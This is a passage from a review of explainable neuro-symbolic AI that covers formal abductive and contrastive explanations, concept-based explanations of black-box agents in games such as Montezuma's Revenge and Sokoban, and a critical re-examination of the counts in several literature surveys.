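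They also argue that GPT-4 is a black box, whereas people can follow the logical search that led to "crosswalk". This helps people trace where a wrong name came from. It doesn't make the name more likely to be right, and only tests on images can show whether it is.

All three methods assign the best name available, even when the right one is missing. Dalal and colleagues point out that CLIP-Dissect's list of common words lacks the specialised terms needed in genetics or medicine. Concept induction has 2 million categories, but it connects images to them only through objects that people listed for each image and whose names match exactly. A neuron that responds to dim light or clutter would still get the name of an object that often appears in dim or cluttered rooms. A concept bottleneck avoids this search because people choose the concepts before training, but the network then has to work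 with their list.

Dalal and colleagues call concept induction model-agnostic because it can be used with many kinds of network without changing them. It is not model-agnostic in the stricter sense of needing only a model's answers, because it needs the activity of hidden neurons. Its scope is also unusual, because a neuron's name explains neither a single prediction nor the whole model. The crosswalk neuron may have a large effect or hardly any on whether the network classifies an image as a street. One way to find out would be to switch the neuron off and check whether the answer changes.

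## Formal explanations: the smallest set of facts that fixes a hybrid system's answer

A formal explanation of a hybrid system's answer lists facts that were enough to determine that answer, so the user can ignore the rest. A reasoning program proves that the explanation holds for every possible input, whereas switching off a neuron shows its effect only on the images someone tries.

### Facts that fix an answer and facts that can change it

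Suppose a system reads two handwritten digits and outputs "yes" if their sum is at least 9. For 9 and 5, the answer is "yes". The first digit alone guarantees this answer, because 9 plus any digit is at least 9. The second digit alone does not, because the first digit could be 0, which would make the sum only 5.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. If v is the input and κ(v) the system's output, a set X of facts guarantees the output if

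κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that agrees with v on X

and X is minimal if it stops doing so when we remove any fact. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change can alter the output while the others stay the same. For 9 and 5, this is again the first digit. Replacing the 9 with a 3 gives 8 and reverses the answer, although replacing it with a 4 does not. No change to the second digit alone can reverse it.

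| Digits | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 5 | {first} | {first} |
| 9 and 9 | {first}, {second} | {first, second} |
| 6 and 5 | {first, second} | {first}, {second} |

In each row, every abductive explanation shares at least one digit with every contrastive one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that this always holds, and that the explanations of each kind are exactly the minimal sets that share a fact with every explanation of the other kind. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can therefore compute all those of the other kind from them. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), it also follows that a fact appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. The 5 in the first row appears in no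 explanation of either kind, so it is irrelevant to the answer.

A minimal set of facts isn't always the smallest one. Suppose a system reads the digits 9, 5 and 4 and checks whether their sum is at least 9. The 9 is enough to guarantee a yes, and so are the 5 and the 4 together. Both sets are minimal because neither would be enough if any fact were removed, but only the first is the smallest.

### Explaining the rules first

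The digits are outputs of a network, so a complete explanation has to go back to the pixels. *Slice and Explain* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a network, which goes through the input features, here the pixels, one by one. If a solver proves that the output stays the same whatever value a pixel takes, the procedure leaves that pixel out of the explanation and lets it vary while the solver tests the next one. Otherwise the pixel stays in.

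Two images of digits have 1,568 pixels in total, so this takes 1,568 proofs. Each proof is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. If the solver treated the whole hybrid system as one object, each proof would also have to include the rules and every combination of digits the network might output.

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by working backwards in two steps. The first step uses only the rules and the symbols they received. A solver takes the rule, the facts "the first digit is 9" and "the second digit is 5", and the assumption that the answer is "no". These contradict one another. The solver then searches for the smallest set of facts that still produces a contradiction, which here is "the first digit is 9".

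The second step explains only the network outputs in that set, one at a time. The second image needs no explanation. For the first image, the method looks for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the output "9". The final explanation is that the answer is "yes" as long as these pixels keep their values, whatever the other pixels and the second image contain.

Paul and colleagues wrote their systems in Scallop, a language that connects networks to Datalog rules. For the first step, they translated the rules into formulas with true-or-false variables and used an existing tool that finds smallest contradictory sets. For the second, they used Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks.

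The order in which Marabou tests the pixels affects which ones end up in the explanation. Take a tiny network that adds up three pixels, each between 0 and 1, and outputs "1" if the sum is at least 1.5. If all three pixels are 1, any two of them guarantee the output, so the pixel tested first is left out. In real images, starting at the top left leaves most of the explanation near the bottom. Paul and colleagues therefore tested dark pixels and those near the edges first, which gave better-looking explanations. These explanations look sensible partly because of the chosen order, and they don't show that the network relies on the included pixels more than on others.

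The method needs a network that classifies each image separately. Paul and colleagues say that minimal results in both steps then guarantee a minimal explanation for the whole system. This is true if each image can only be a 0 or a 1, but it seems too strong for ten digits. For 6 and 5, the rules need both digits. Suppose leaving out one more pixel would allow the network to classify the 6 as an 8, but as no other wrong digit. The method keeps this pixel because the digit could change, even though 8 + 5 is also at least 9. The explanation still guarantees the answer, but it contains an unnecessary pixel.

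The method also treats each network output as one definite symbol, so it cannot explain some of DeepProbLog's answers. For the two blurred images described earlier, the most probable digits were 0 and 0, but the most probable sum was 2, which the facts "0" and "0" cannot explain.

### Three tasks and five ways to explain them

Paul and colleagues tested three kinds of task. In the first, the system compares two binary numbers of three or four handwritten digits each. For example, 000 is not greater than 101 because the first number starts with 0 and the second starts with 1. In the second task, the system checks whether a string of six to ten handwritten zeros and ones fits a pattern, such as starting with 1, containing 11 and ending with 0.

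The third task uses a grid of 25 cells from the game Pac-Man. The system has to find the length of the shortest path from the player to a flag, and the explanation shows why no shorter path exists. The explanation must always include the positions of the player and the flag. To find which ghosts matter, one can remove them one by one, putting back only those whose removal would allow a shorter path.

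Three of the five methods begin by explaining the rules. Two of these are versions of the formal method. In the strict version, the remaining pixels can take any value. In the limited version, each can change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 for the Pac-Man grid. The third method replaces Marabou with SHAP, a popular technique that estimates, without proof, how much each feature contributed to an output. Of the other two methods, one applies SHAP to the whole hybrid and the other applies it to a purely neural network trained for the same task. The table shows average explanation sizes and times for the longest strings and the grid.

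| Method | Ten-digit strings, pixels (of 7,840) | Time | Pac-Man grid, pixels (of 10,000) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, strict proof | 1,422 | 2 min 42 s | 1,617 | 8 min 13 s |
| Rules first, limited proof | 742 | 2 min 18 s | 1,033 | 10 min 4 s |
| Rules first, then SHAP | 1,570 | 1 s | 1,728 | 1 s |
| SHAP on the whole hybrid | 435 | 25 min 53 s | 456 | 20 h 46 min |
| SHAP on a purely neural network | 4,474 | 10 s | 7,038 | 5 min 14 s |

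SHAP, applied to the whole hybrid system, gave the smallest explanations, but they were the least useful. Their pixels were scattered over every image, including images that had no effect on the answer. The rules-first methods kept an average of only 3 of the 10 digits and between 4 and 5 of the 25 grid cells.

This first step took very little time, since the version with SHAP needed about a second in total. Nearly all the time went into the proofs about pixels, which removed few pixels on the grid. The strict proof kept 1,617 of the about 1,780 pixels in the relevant cells. A user who only wants to know which cells mattered could stop after the first step.

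Paul and colleagues did not try to compute a formal explanation of a whole hybrid at once, so their claim that this would take too much computation rests on argument and on SHAP's long running times. They found that the purely neural networks, with up to 7,500 units in a layer, were too large for Marabou to explain in a reasonable time. The hybrids needed only two layers of 10 units for the digits and one of 128 for the grid. Dividing the work made the systems easier to explain, and the hybrids were also more accurate on every task.

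### Do hybrid systems explain themselves?

Paul and colleagues dispute the common view that neuro-symbolic systems are self-explanatory. They argue that the interaction between the network and the rules can make such a system even harder to understand than a network alone. *Π-NeSy* (2025) claims that, as far as its authors know, current neuro-symbolic approaches cannot explain their conclusions in a detailed and useful way. Its system gives sufficient reasons and "even if" statements, such as "even if the second digit were 0, the answer would still be yes".

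That claim goes too far, since DeepProbLog's proofs show exactly how the rules led from digits to a sum. But a proof records how the system reached its answer, while a minimal reason gives only the facts needed to fix that answer. For 9 and 5, the proof is "the first is a 9, the second is a 5, 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 is at least 9". Every step is correct, but a reader might think that the 5 mattered. The minimal reason, "the first is a 9", leaves out the 5 but also leaves out the sum. The difference grows with the size of the task, because a full record of a path search lists many routes unrelated to the ghosts that blocked the way.

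Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, studied how such details affect readers. They analysed the answers of 99 people who learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, participants saw two examples with explanations from a logic program, then classified six new ones without explanations. One group saw the full explanations. For the other groups, the researchers removed details that made no difference among these examples, merged details with the same effect (such as "water or mud"), or did both.

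People who saw merged details classified more accurately than those who saw full explanations. Removing details alone did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants answered significantly faster only when the explanations both merged and removed details. The overall effect on accuracy was barely significant, and one group had only 15 people. The study supports shortening explanations to save readers effort, but it gives little reason to expect that leaving out irrelevant facts alone helps people understand a rule better.

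A hybrid system can explain itself by displaying its steps, but it doesn't automatically show which facts were enough to determine its answer. Finding those facts takes a separate computation after the answer. The resulting explanation is local, post-hoc and model-specific. It is a sound rule about the system's outputs, but it doesn't describe how the system computed them.

### The cost for larger networks

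Most recent work on computing these explanations faster concerns networks without rules, but the results also apply to the second step of the hybrid method. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges units that behave alike to get a smaller network whose outputs are ranges that always contain the original network's outputs. A set of pixels that guarantees the answer in the smaller network therefore guarantees it in the original too. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again.

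The table compares this with proofs on the original network and with Anchors, a fast method that tests random changes to the input. The last column shows how often the pixels that Anchors selected guaranteed the answer.

| Images | Original network | With merged units | Anchors | Anchors sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.5 min | 2 min | 0.6 s | 25 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 31 min | 20 min | 1.2 s | 3 |
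| Traffic signs | 6.5 h | 2.8 h | 0.1 s | 17 |

Even the faster method needed almost three hours on average to explain a single image of a traffic sign. But the low figures for Anchors show that the proofs provide something sampling usually does not. Other kinds of network can be just as slow to explain. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports times on the order of hours for networks whose units send pulses, and switches to a different type of solver for that reason.

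*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by excluding many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately is not enough for this. In the network with three pixels, each pixel can vary alone without changing the output, but two together can change it. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group. For one traffic-sign network, it found explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for the leading exact method. It also produced what Boumazouza and colleagues believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

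FAME's guarantee is weaker, however. It holds only if no pixel changes by more than 0.01 for the traffic signs or 0.05 for the digits, whereas Paul and colleagues' strict version allows any change. FAME's explanations may also contain unnecessary pixels, because its upper limits are conservative. Checking for these pixels with an exact solver raised the average time for the same traffic-sign network from 7.4 to 138 seconds.

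### Concepts instead of pixels

Even a fast proof may produce an explanation that nobody can use. A list of 322 pixel values doesn't tell a driver why the network recognised a stop sign. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, apply the same two definitions to named concepts. They use CLIP to find a direction for each concept in a network's internal representation, then erase concepts and check whether the answer changes. For some images of ships, the network still answered "ship" when every listed concept except "harbour" was erased. From this, a reader can see that the network may be relying on the background.

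Checking every combination would take too long, since 20 concepts have more than a million combinations. To avoid this, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. Erasing all the other concepts at once is then the worst case, which a single run of the network can test. The researchers present evidence for this assumption, but if it fails for an image, a set that passes the test may not be sufficient. Erasing one concept can also disturb others, and the result applies only to versions of a single image with concepts erased.

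Symbols with readable names may not mean what they seem to mean. In the exclusive-or system whose network had swapped 0 and 1, Marabou could find pixels in an image of a 0 and prove that they guarantee the reading "1". The proof would be correct about the network's output, but it wouldn't show that the image contains a 1.

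## Explaining a black-box agent in the user's own vocabulary

Formal explanations need a system that already reasons with symbols, but many agents, which are programs that choose one action after another to reach a goal, have no symbols that a user could read. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) adds symbols from outside without changing the agent. When a user asks why the agent didn't follow another plan, a separate procedure answers in concepts that the user has supplied and the agent doesn't use.

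Questions of this kind are contrastive. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that someone who asks why a car took road A usually wants to know why it took road A instead of another. "The other road takes longer" is a good answer. Researchers call the rejected alternative the "foil". The evidence for the contrast here is a sample of situations from a simulator, rather than a proof as in the previous section.

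### A skull on the left

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over the skull and go to the key. The user asks why it doesn't walk left instead of jumping. In the simulator this fails, because the character runs into the skull. The user might not recognise what went wrong from a video of the failure, so the system explains that moving left failed because the condition "no skull on the left" was false.

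A condition that must be true for an action to work is a precondition. The system finds the missing one as follows:

1. The user lists concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and gives examples of game states with and without each.
2. The system trains a classifier for each concept, which detects whether a state has it. It also adds the opposite of each concept to the list.
3. It runs the foil in the simulator up to the first action that fails. Every concept absent from that state is a candidate.
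4. It samples nearby states by taking random steps from states in the plan or the foil. Whenever the failed action works in a sampled state, the system rejects all candidates absent from that state.
5. It gives the user a candidate that remains.

Suppose three concepts are absent when the character walks into the skull, and the system samples three other states.

| State | Moving left works | No skull on the left | Next to a ladder | Holding the key |
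|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | true | true | false |
| 2 | yes | true | false | false |
| 3 | no | false | true | false |

State 1 rules out the key, since the character can move left without it, and state 2 also rules out the ladder. State 3 rules out nothing, because the action failed there, so only "no skull on the left" remains.

If a door opens with either a key or a hammer, the search would wrongly reject both concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore allow compound concepts such as "key or hammer". A program can generate these from the user's list, although the number of combinations grows quickly.

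### Plans that work but cost more

A second foil is to attack the skull, an action the researchers added to the game for illustration. The attack works but has a high cost. To explain this, the system looks for a statement of the form "this action costs at least k when these concepts are present", where k is the lowest cost it found among sampled states with those concepts. Here it finds that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, far more than the agent's whole plan. For a foil with several costly steps, the system adds up the minimum costs until they exceed the cost of the plan. It starts with one concept per step and uses more only if it has to.

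Both kinds of answer can be wrong if the sample is too small. The action may have a lower cost in a state the system never visited, or a concept may have been present by coincidence whenever the action worked.

### Confidence when the classifiers make mistakes

The system therefore calculates the probability that a concept is a precondition. Let p be the share of all states in which the concept is present. If the concept is a precondition, it is present whenever the action works. If it isn't, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it is present in the same share p of the states where the action works. Each time the action works and the concept is present, the odds that it is a precondition therefore increase by a factor of 1/p. The odds double for a concept present in half of all states, but hardly change for one present in 99 per cent.

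A classifier can also miss a concept that is there. Suppose p is 0.8 for "no skull on the left", and the classifier detects this concept in 99 per cent of the states that have it and wrongly reports it in 1 per cent of the others. For a state in which moving left works, the probabilities are:

| Classifier's output | If it is a precondition | If it is not | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 0.99 | 0.8 · 0.99 + 0.2 · 0.01 = 0.794 | multiplied by 1.25 |
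| absent | 0.01 | 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.99 = 0.206 | divided by 20.6 |

Starting from even odds, a single "absent" lowers the confidence from 50 to about 5 per cent, and it takes 14 outputs of "present" to offset it. But the system keeps the candidate, because it rejects a concept only when its probability falls below a cutoff (1 per cent in the experiments). Under the strict rule of step 4, classifier errors had sometimes eliminated the right concept and left no candidates.

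Sreedharan and colleagues checked their assumptions on one of their games. An irrelevant concept was about as common in states where an action worked as in states in general, with the shares differing by at most 0.018. The corresponding assumption about costs was less accurate, with differences of up to 0.11. Sreedharan and colleagues also treated the concepts as independent, although many of the users' concepts overlapped or meant the same thing.

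### Tests in two games

The second game was Sokoban, in which a player pushes a box to a target. The researchers made three versions with different rules. In the first, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing the box. In the second, pushing costs 10 instead of 1 while the switch is off. In the third, pushing from certain pink cells costs 10. Thirteen graduate students tried the games and described the concepts they thought mattered. The system used 18 of these concepts for the switch and 32 for the pink cells. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers themselves wrote ten concepts for each of two screens.

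The classifiers were more than 99 per cent accurate on average. For Sokoban, however, a classifier that always output "absent" might also have scored well, because there were only about 200 positive examples per concept and all other sampled states served as negative ones.

The search found the right precondition or cost for all seven foils. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the two Sokoban costs and 0.86 for one of the Montezuma foils, but only slightly above 0.5 for the other three. Those three depended on conditions that are nearly always true, such as having no skull on the left, so each observation added little evidence. The right concept still came first because the search had eliminated all the others. Withholding explanations with a confidence below 0.8 would have excluded three correct ones.

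These tests favoured the method because the right concept was always on the list. The researchers had chosen the Montezuma concepts with the failures in mind.

### What the user studies measured

In one study, twenty graduate students saw a failed foil with two explanations, one that named the missing precondition and one that only identified which action failed and where. Nineteen found the explanation with the precondition more useful. Participants rated the completeness of their chosen explanation at about 3.5 out of 5, and the few who commented mostly wanted to know more about the rules, such as which actions would have worked.

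Another 20 students compared an explanation of costs in terms of concepts with a plain list of each action's cost. In the paper's results table, 16 of them preferred the explanation with concepts, but in its appendix the number is 14. If 14 is correct, the preference could be due to chance (p is about 0.06 in a one-sided test).

In the last study, students had to solve the Sokoban version with the switch. Whenever they tried to push the box with the switch off, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read which precondition was missing. The other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions an agent would focus on. The highlighted area always included the switch.

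| Explanation | Participants | Average time (seconds) | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers discarded 12 of 60 responses from participants who did not confirm looking at the explanation. The result is unsurprising, since the first group read what they had to do next. It supports the claim that naming a condition helps people learn a task, but the study did not test whether it helps them understand an agent better.

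Saliency maps are also a weak alternative. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people tried to identify an agent's goal from different kinds of explanation. With SARFA, a saliency method, they were right only 22.5 per cent of the time, and they consistently mistook the agent's goal for a different one.

### A description of the task, not of the agent

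Michel–Delétie and Sarker classify the method as local, post-hoc and model-agnostic. It works for any agent, learned or programmed, as long as the system can sample states from the agent's model of the task. Many black boxes don't provide this access. For example, a user who can only watch a robot has no simulator to query.

The explanation is local because it answers a question about one foil, and because the symbolic model behind it only has to be right near the plan and the foil. For each state s in that region and each action a, the model has to satisfy

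concepts(result of a in s) = predicted result of a, given concepts(s)

and give the right cost. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such a model always exists if the number of states is finite, since every state could have its own concept. But a concept like "state 4,071" would tell the user nothing, so the result doesn't guarantee a readable model in the user's own terms.

This symbolic model describes the game's rules rather than the agent's computation, so its explanations can be accurate about the task without being faithful to the agent. "Moving left fails when there is a skull on the left" is true regardless of why the agent jumped. An agent that had learned to jump at every opportunity would get the same explanation as one that had recognised the danger.

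Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly with its own model of the task, in which case its behaviour will at least be consistent with the explanation. They warn that if the agent reasons incorrectly, the user may trust it more than they should. They also say that a person and an agent who are improving a plan together may only need what they call a "preference account", which explains why one plan is better than another regardless of how the agent found it.

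An account of an agent's preferences isn't enough to check the agent for bias, however, because a true statement about costs could still be fair-washing. This is partly why Michel–Delétie and Sarker question how much post-hoc methods contribute to trustworthiness.

Finding the agent's own reasons requires looking inside it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines agents that play Sokoban and reports evidence that they internally represent concepts used for planning. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a 2026 method by Kekić and co-authors that treats the agent and its surroundings as one system and reduces it to a small causal model that responds to interventions in the same way.

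### The case for a shared language

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems should be able to communicate in symbols whether or not they think in them. One alternative is for people to learn to understand the machine's internal representations, which the researchers consider a poor way to design our future. The other is for people and machines to exchange raw data such as videos, highlighted images and recorded movements. This works for simple cases, but they argue that it takes far too much mental effort for complex tasks. They suggest that humans developed symbolic language to avoid that effort, and even mostly physical skills like basketball have named moves.

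The symbols must already mean something to people, because abstractions that a machine develops for efficiency may not match human ones and so can't be relied on as a shared language. Users should also be able to instruct the agent in the same language, for example by saying "never push the box while the switch is off" instead of ranking dozens of recorded games.

The argument for communicating in symbols is convincing where people already have words for what matters, as they do in most tasks that humans designed. But the fact that symbols suit the listener is no reason to think that the machine's own computation can be described in those words. Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether AI systems need symbols for their internal reasoning.

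Users also differ in the words they know. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2024 method by Soni that groups users into types, learns which explanations work for each type, and estimates a new user's type during the conversation. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses a language model to mediate between the user and the planning system.

### When the right concept is missing

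The most serious objection to user-supplied concepts is that they may omit the one that matters. Sreedharan and colleagues' search can detect this omission if it rejects every candidate. The system then asks the user for more concepts, perhaps showing a saliency map as a hint, and tests whether any of the new ones resolves the question.

But the search doesn't always run out of candidates. Suppose a delivery robot can't cross ice, and the user's list includes "daylight" but not "ice". If all the successful crossings in the sample took place by day, the system will report that the robot needs daylight. Users who already believed this would see their belief confirmed, a danger that Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge. A larger sample would help, but not if daylight and ice-free ground always occur together.

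If the user knows the concept but didn't list it, the system can learn it. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, which does this for users who want to tell an agent what to do or avoid. PRESCA uses causal links between the new concept and known ones to reduce the feedback it needs from the user, and the researchers tested it in a Minecraft environment. However, *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) notes that users sometimes don't realise that a robot is unaware of an object or an action.

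Explanation is harder when no human has the concept. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that the machine should then teach it, as tutoring programs do. There is some evidence that this can work. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had taught itself the game, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. But they were among the best players in the world, and ordinary users probably could not learn an agent's concepts as easily.

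Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in the later *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words into language models and asked the models what they meant. One description of a word that stood for incorrect answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They tested such descriptions by substituting them for the new word in the model's instructions and checking whether they had the same effect. Some of the descriptions that worked contained words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model in a similar way. A description can therefore pass the test without telling a person what the new word means.

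## What the literature reviews count, and how far the counts can be trusted

The eight cases were chosen for their variety, so they cannot show which kinds of explanation are common. Researchers try to find out through literature reviews, in which they search for published papers, sort them into categories and count them. Earlier sections cited three such reviews, and Stan and colleagues also give the totals from a 2024 review by Ciatto and co-authors. At first sight, the results are hard to reconcile.

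| Review | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michel–Delétie and Sarker | Neuro-symbolic papers about trustworthy AI, 2021–2022 | 24 of 34 classified papers have built-in explanations |
| Stan and colleagues | Symbolic explanation of deep networks, 2017 to June 2025 | 79 extraction, 71 injection, 123 hybrid |
| Ciatto and co-authors | Methods for extraction or injection | 132 extraction, 117 injection |
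| Zhang and Sheng | Neuro-symbolic AI in general, to February 2024 | 184 of 191 studies in the two lowest of five explainability classes |

### Two years of conference papers

Michel–Delétie and Sarker searched the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of eight AI conferences. These contained more than 10,000 papers, too many to read, so they ran two keyword searches. In the first, they looked for titles with words such as "symbol", "logic", "concept" or "rule", and kept the papers whose text often used words such as "interpretable", "fair" or "safe". In the second, they looked for titles about trustworthiness and kept the papers that mentioned "symbol" several times. The paper on monotonic graph networks, *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, has none of their symbolic keywords in its title, so only the second search could have found it.

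They then checked the remaining papers against two conditions. Symbols had to play an active part in the system, so a method that only displays its explanation as a graph, without using the graph, did not qualify. Trustworthiness also had to be a central aim of the research, which they admit made the selection partly subjective. They report that 54 papers passed. One was about fairness, one was about safety, and the rest were about interpretability. Only five papers included user studies, including those on SELOR and on explaining agents in users' own concepts.

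Sixteen of the 54 papers were about rule learning, in which deep learning produces a set of rules or a decision tree that then does the classifying. Michel–Delétie and Sarker left these out when they classified explanations, because such methods are always built-in and model-specific, and usually global. That makes sense in a study of how methods differ, but a count of what is common has to include them. The last column of the table adds them back, assuming that all 16 are global. Each pair of rows omits the papers whose classification was ambiguous.

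| Explanation | Without rule learning (34 papers) | With rule learning (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 18 (53%) | 18 (36%) |
| Global | 13 (38%) | 29 (58%) |
| Built-in | 24 (71%) | 40 (80%) |
| After-the-fact | 8 (24%) | 8 (16%) |
| Model-specific | 25 (74%) | 41 (82%) |
| Model-agnostic | 7 (21%) | 7 (14%) |

Including the 16 rule-learning papers increases the majorities for built-in and model-specific explanations, but it reverses the result for scope, so that global explanations outnumber local ones. This holds if at least 11 of the 16 papers are global and the rest are local. If at least 13 are global, global explanations have a majority.

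The majorities for stage and model dependence are also largely the same finding, because built-in methods are nearly always model-specific. Scope seems unrelated to stage: in the review's classification table, 13 of the 18 local methods and 9 of the 13 global ones are built-in.

### Errors in the counts

The manuscript's text gives a total of 54 papers, but its yearly figures (18 and 37) add up to 55 and its conference figures to 53. The correct total is probably 53, because the manuscript cites 53 different papers as part of the survey: 16 on rule learning, 36 sorted by symbolic structure, and the one on safety. Without the papers on rule learning, fairness and safety, 35 papers remain to be classified, not 34.

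The classification table has other errors. A method for detecting fake news is listed as both local and global, and a method that finds interactions between words in a language model is listed as both model-specific and ambiguous. Two rule-learning papers are in the table although the review excludes such papers. A few other papers are missing from one or more dimensions. As a result, the table lists 25 built-in and 26 model-specific papers, each one more than the published total.

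To see whether this matters, we can remove the two rule-learning papers and compare the rest with the 35 that should be in the table. At least 23 of the 35 are built-in and at least 23 are model-specific, so both are still majorities. Between 17 and 21 are local, depending on how we classify the fake-news method and three papers with no entry for scope. A majority of 35 is 18, so correcting the table alone could eliminate the small majority for local explanations, even with rule learning left out.

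The figures may also change. In April 2026, the website of the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* listed the manuscript as a third submission, still under review. In their cover letter, Michel–Delétie and Sarker regret that the review is no longer up to date, mainly because of delays in peer review. The period it covers ends before LINC and Logic-LM appeared.

### Is there a turn to hybrids?

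Stan and colleagues cover a longer period, so they can describe trends. They describe a marked turn towards hybrids after 2020, as part of a shift from explaining black boxes to building explanations into the models. Their yearly figures, grouped into three periods, support only part of this account.

| | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 7 (27%) | 37 (37%) | 35 (24%) |
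| Injection | 11 (42%) | 18 (18%) | 42 (29%) |
| Hybrid | 8 (31%) | 46 (46%) | 69 (47%) |
| All studies | 26 | 101 | 146 |

The share of hybrids rose between the first two periods and then stayed almost the same. Only 26 studies date from 2017 to 2019, so the early rise could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.17 in a simple test of proportions). The larger recent change is from extraction, whose share fell by 13 percentage points, to injection, whose share rose by 11.

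There are certainly more hybrids than before, because the whole field has grown. The last period is half a year shorter than the one before it, so yearly averages give a fairer comparison. On average, hybrid studies rose from about 15 to 28 a year, and injection studies from 6 to 17. Extraction studies also grew slightly, from about 12 to 14 a year, although Stan and colleagues say that extraction has levelled off because they count 37 studies in one period and 35 in the next. Injection was the largest category in 2017 and 2018, so the figures don't show that the field began by explaining finished networks.

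The shift that Stan and colleagues describe is real if injection counts as building explanations in, because injection and hybrids together rose from 63 to 76 per cent. But nearly all of this increase came from injection, which often leaves nothing to read in the finished network. The figures show that researchers increasingly use symbols to influence how networks learn, but they are much weaker evidence that more of the resulting systems can explain their answers.

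### How the 273 studies were chosen

These shares also depend on an unusual selection procedure. The database search returned 49,836 records. After removing duplicates and keeping only highly ranked journals and conferences, Stan and colleagues had 3,749 papers. A program sorted these into 58 topics and selected about 15 per cent of each topic, 535 papers in total, using the score

score = 0.55 · diversity + 0.45 · centrality

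A paper's diversity is high if no other paper in the topic is very similar to it, and its centrality is high if it is close to the topic's average. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a topic contains 12 papers on nearly the same method and 8 that differ from everything else. One of the 12 might have a diversity of 0.1 and a centrality of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.46. One of the 8 might have 0.9 and 0.3, which gives 0.63. The topic's three places then all go to unusual papers, although these are the minority. Selecting papers this way shows the range of a field well, but the selection is a poor guide to how common each method is.

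Stan and colleagues checked that the selected papers had the same spread of publication years as the others, and were about as close as the others to the vocabulary of symbolic AI, neural networks and explanation. These checks don't show whether the selection preserved the original proportions of extraction, injection and hybrids. To know that, someone would have to classify a random sample of the 3,749 papers.

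Of the 535 selected papers, 262 met the criteria. Experts added 11 more during peer review, because the search had missed important work on differentiable logic and concept bottlenecks, both of which are hybrid categories. If all 11 additions were hybrids, the original 262 studies included 112 hybrids, or 43 per cent instead of 45. Hybrids would still be the largest group.

Errors in classification could matter more. At least seven studies are listed under two of the three main categories, but the totals add up to exactly 273, so the counts depend on which category was chosen for each of these studies. Entropy-based logic networks are listed under "neural decision trees" although they are not trees, but this does not affect the totals because both are hybrids. It is less clear why the hybrids include a method that uses Gaussian mixture models to fill in missing parts of images, or one that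 finds the topics of documents. Stan and colleagues acknowledge that they expect errors near the boundaries between categories, and ask readers to treat their corpus as a map of the literature instead of a complete survey.

### A scale on which almost everything scores low

Zhang and Sheng rated systems on how readable they are, not on when symbols enter them. Their two criteria were whether people can read the representation that connects the network to the symbols and whether they can follow the decision.

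| Class | Connection between network and symbols | Decision | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | hidden | hidden | 74 |
| Medium-low | partly readable | partly readable | 110 |
| Medium | at least one of the two is fully readable | | 3 |
| Medium-high | readable | readable | 1 |
| High | the network and the logic share one representation | readable | 3 |

The two lowest classes contain 184 of the 191 studies, or 96 per cent. The scale is very strict, so this result is less damning than it looks for a field that promises readable systems. Even an explicit rule does little to raise a system's rating if an ordinary network supplies the symbols, as the low rating of a digit-adding system showed.

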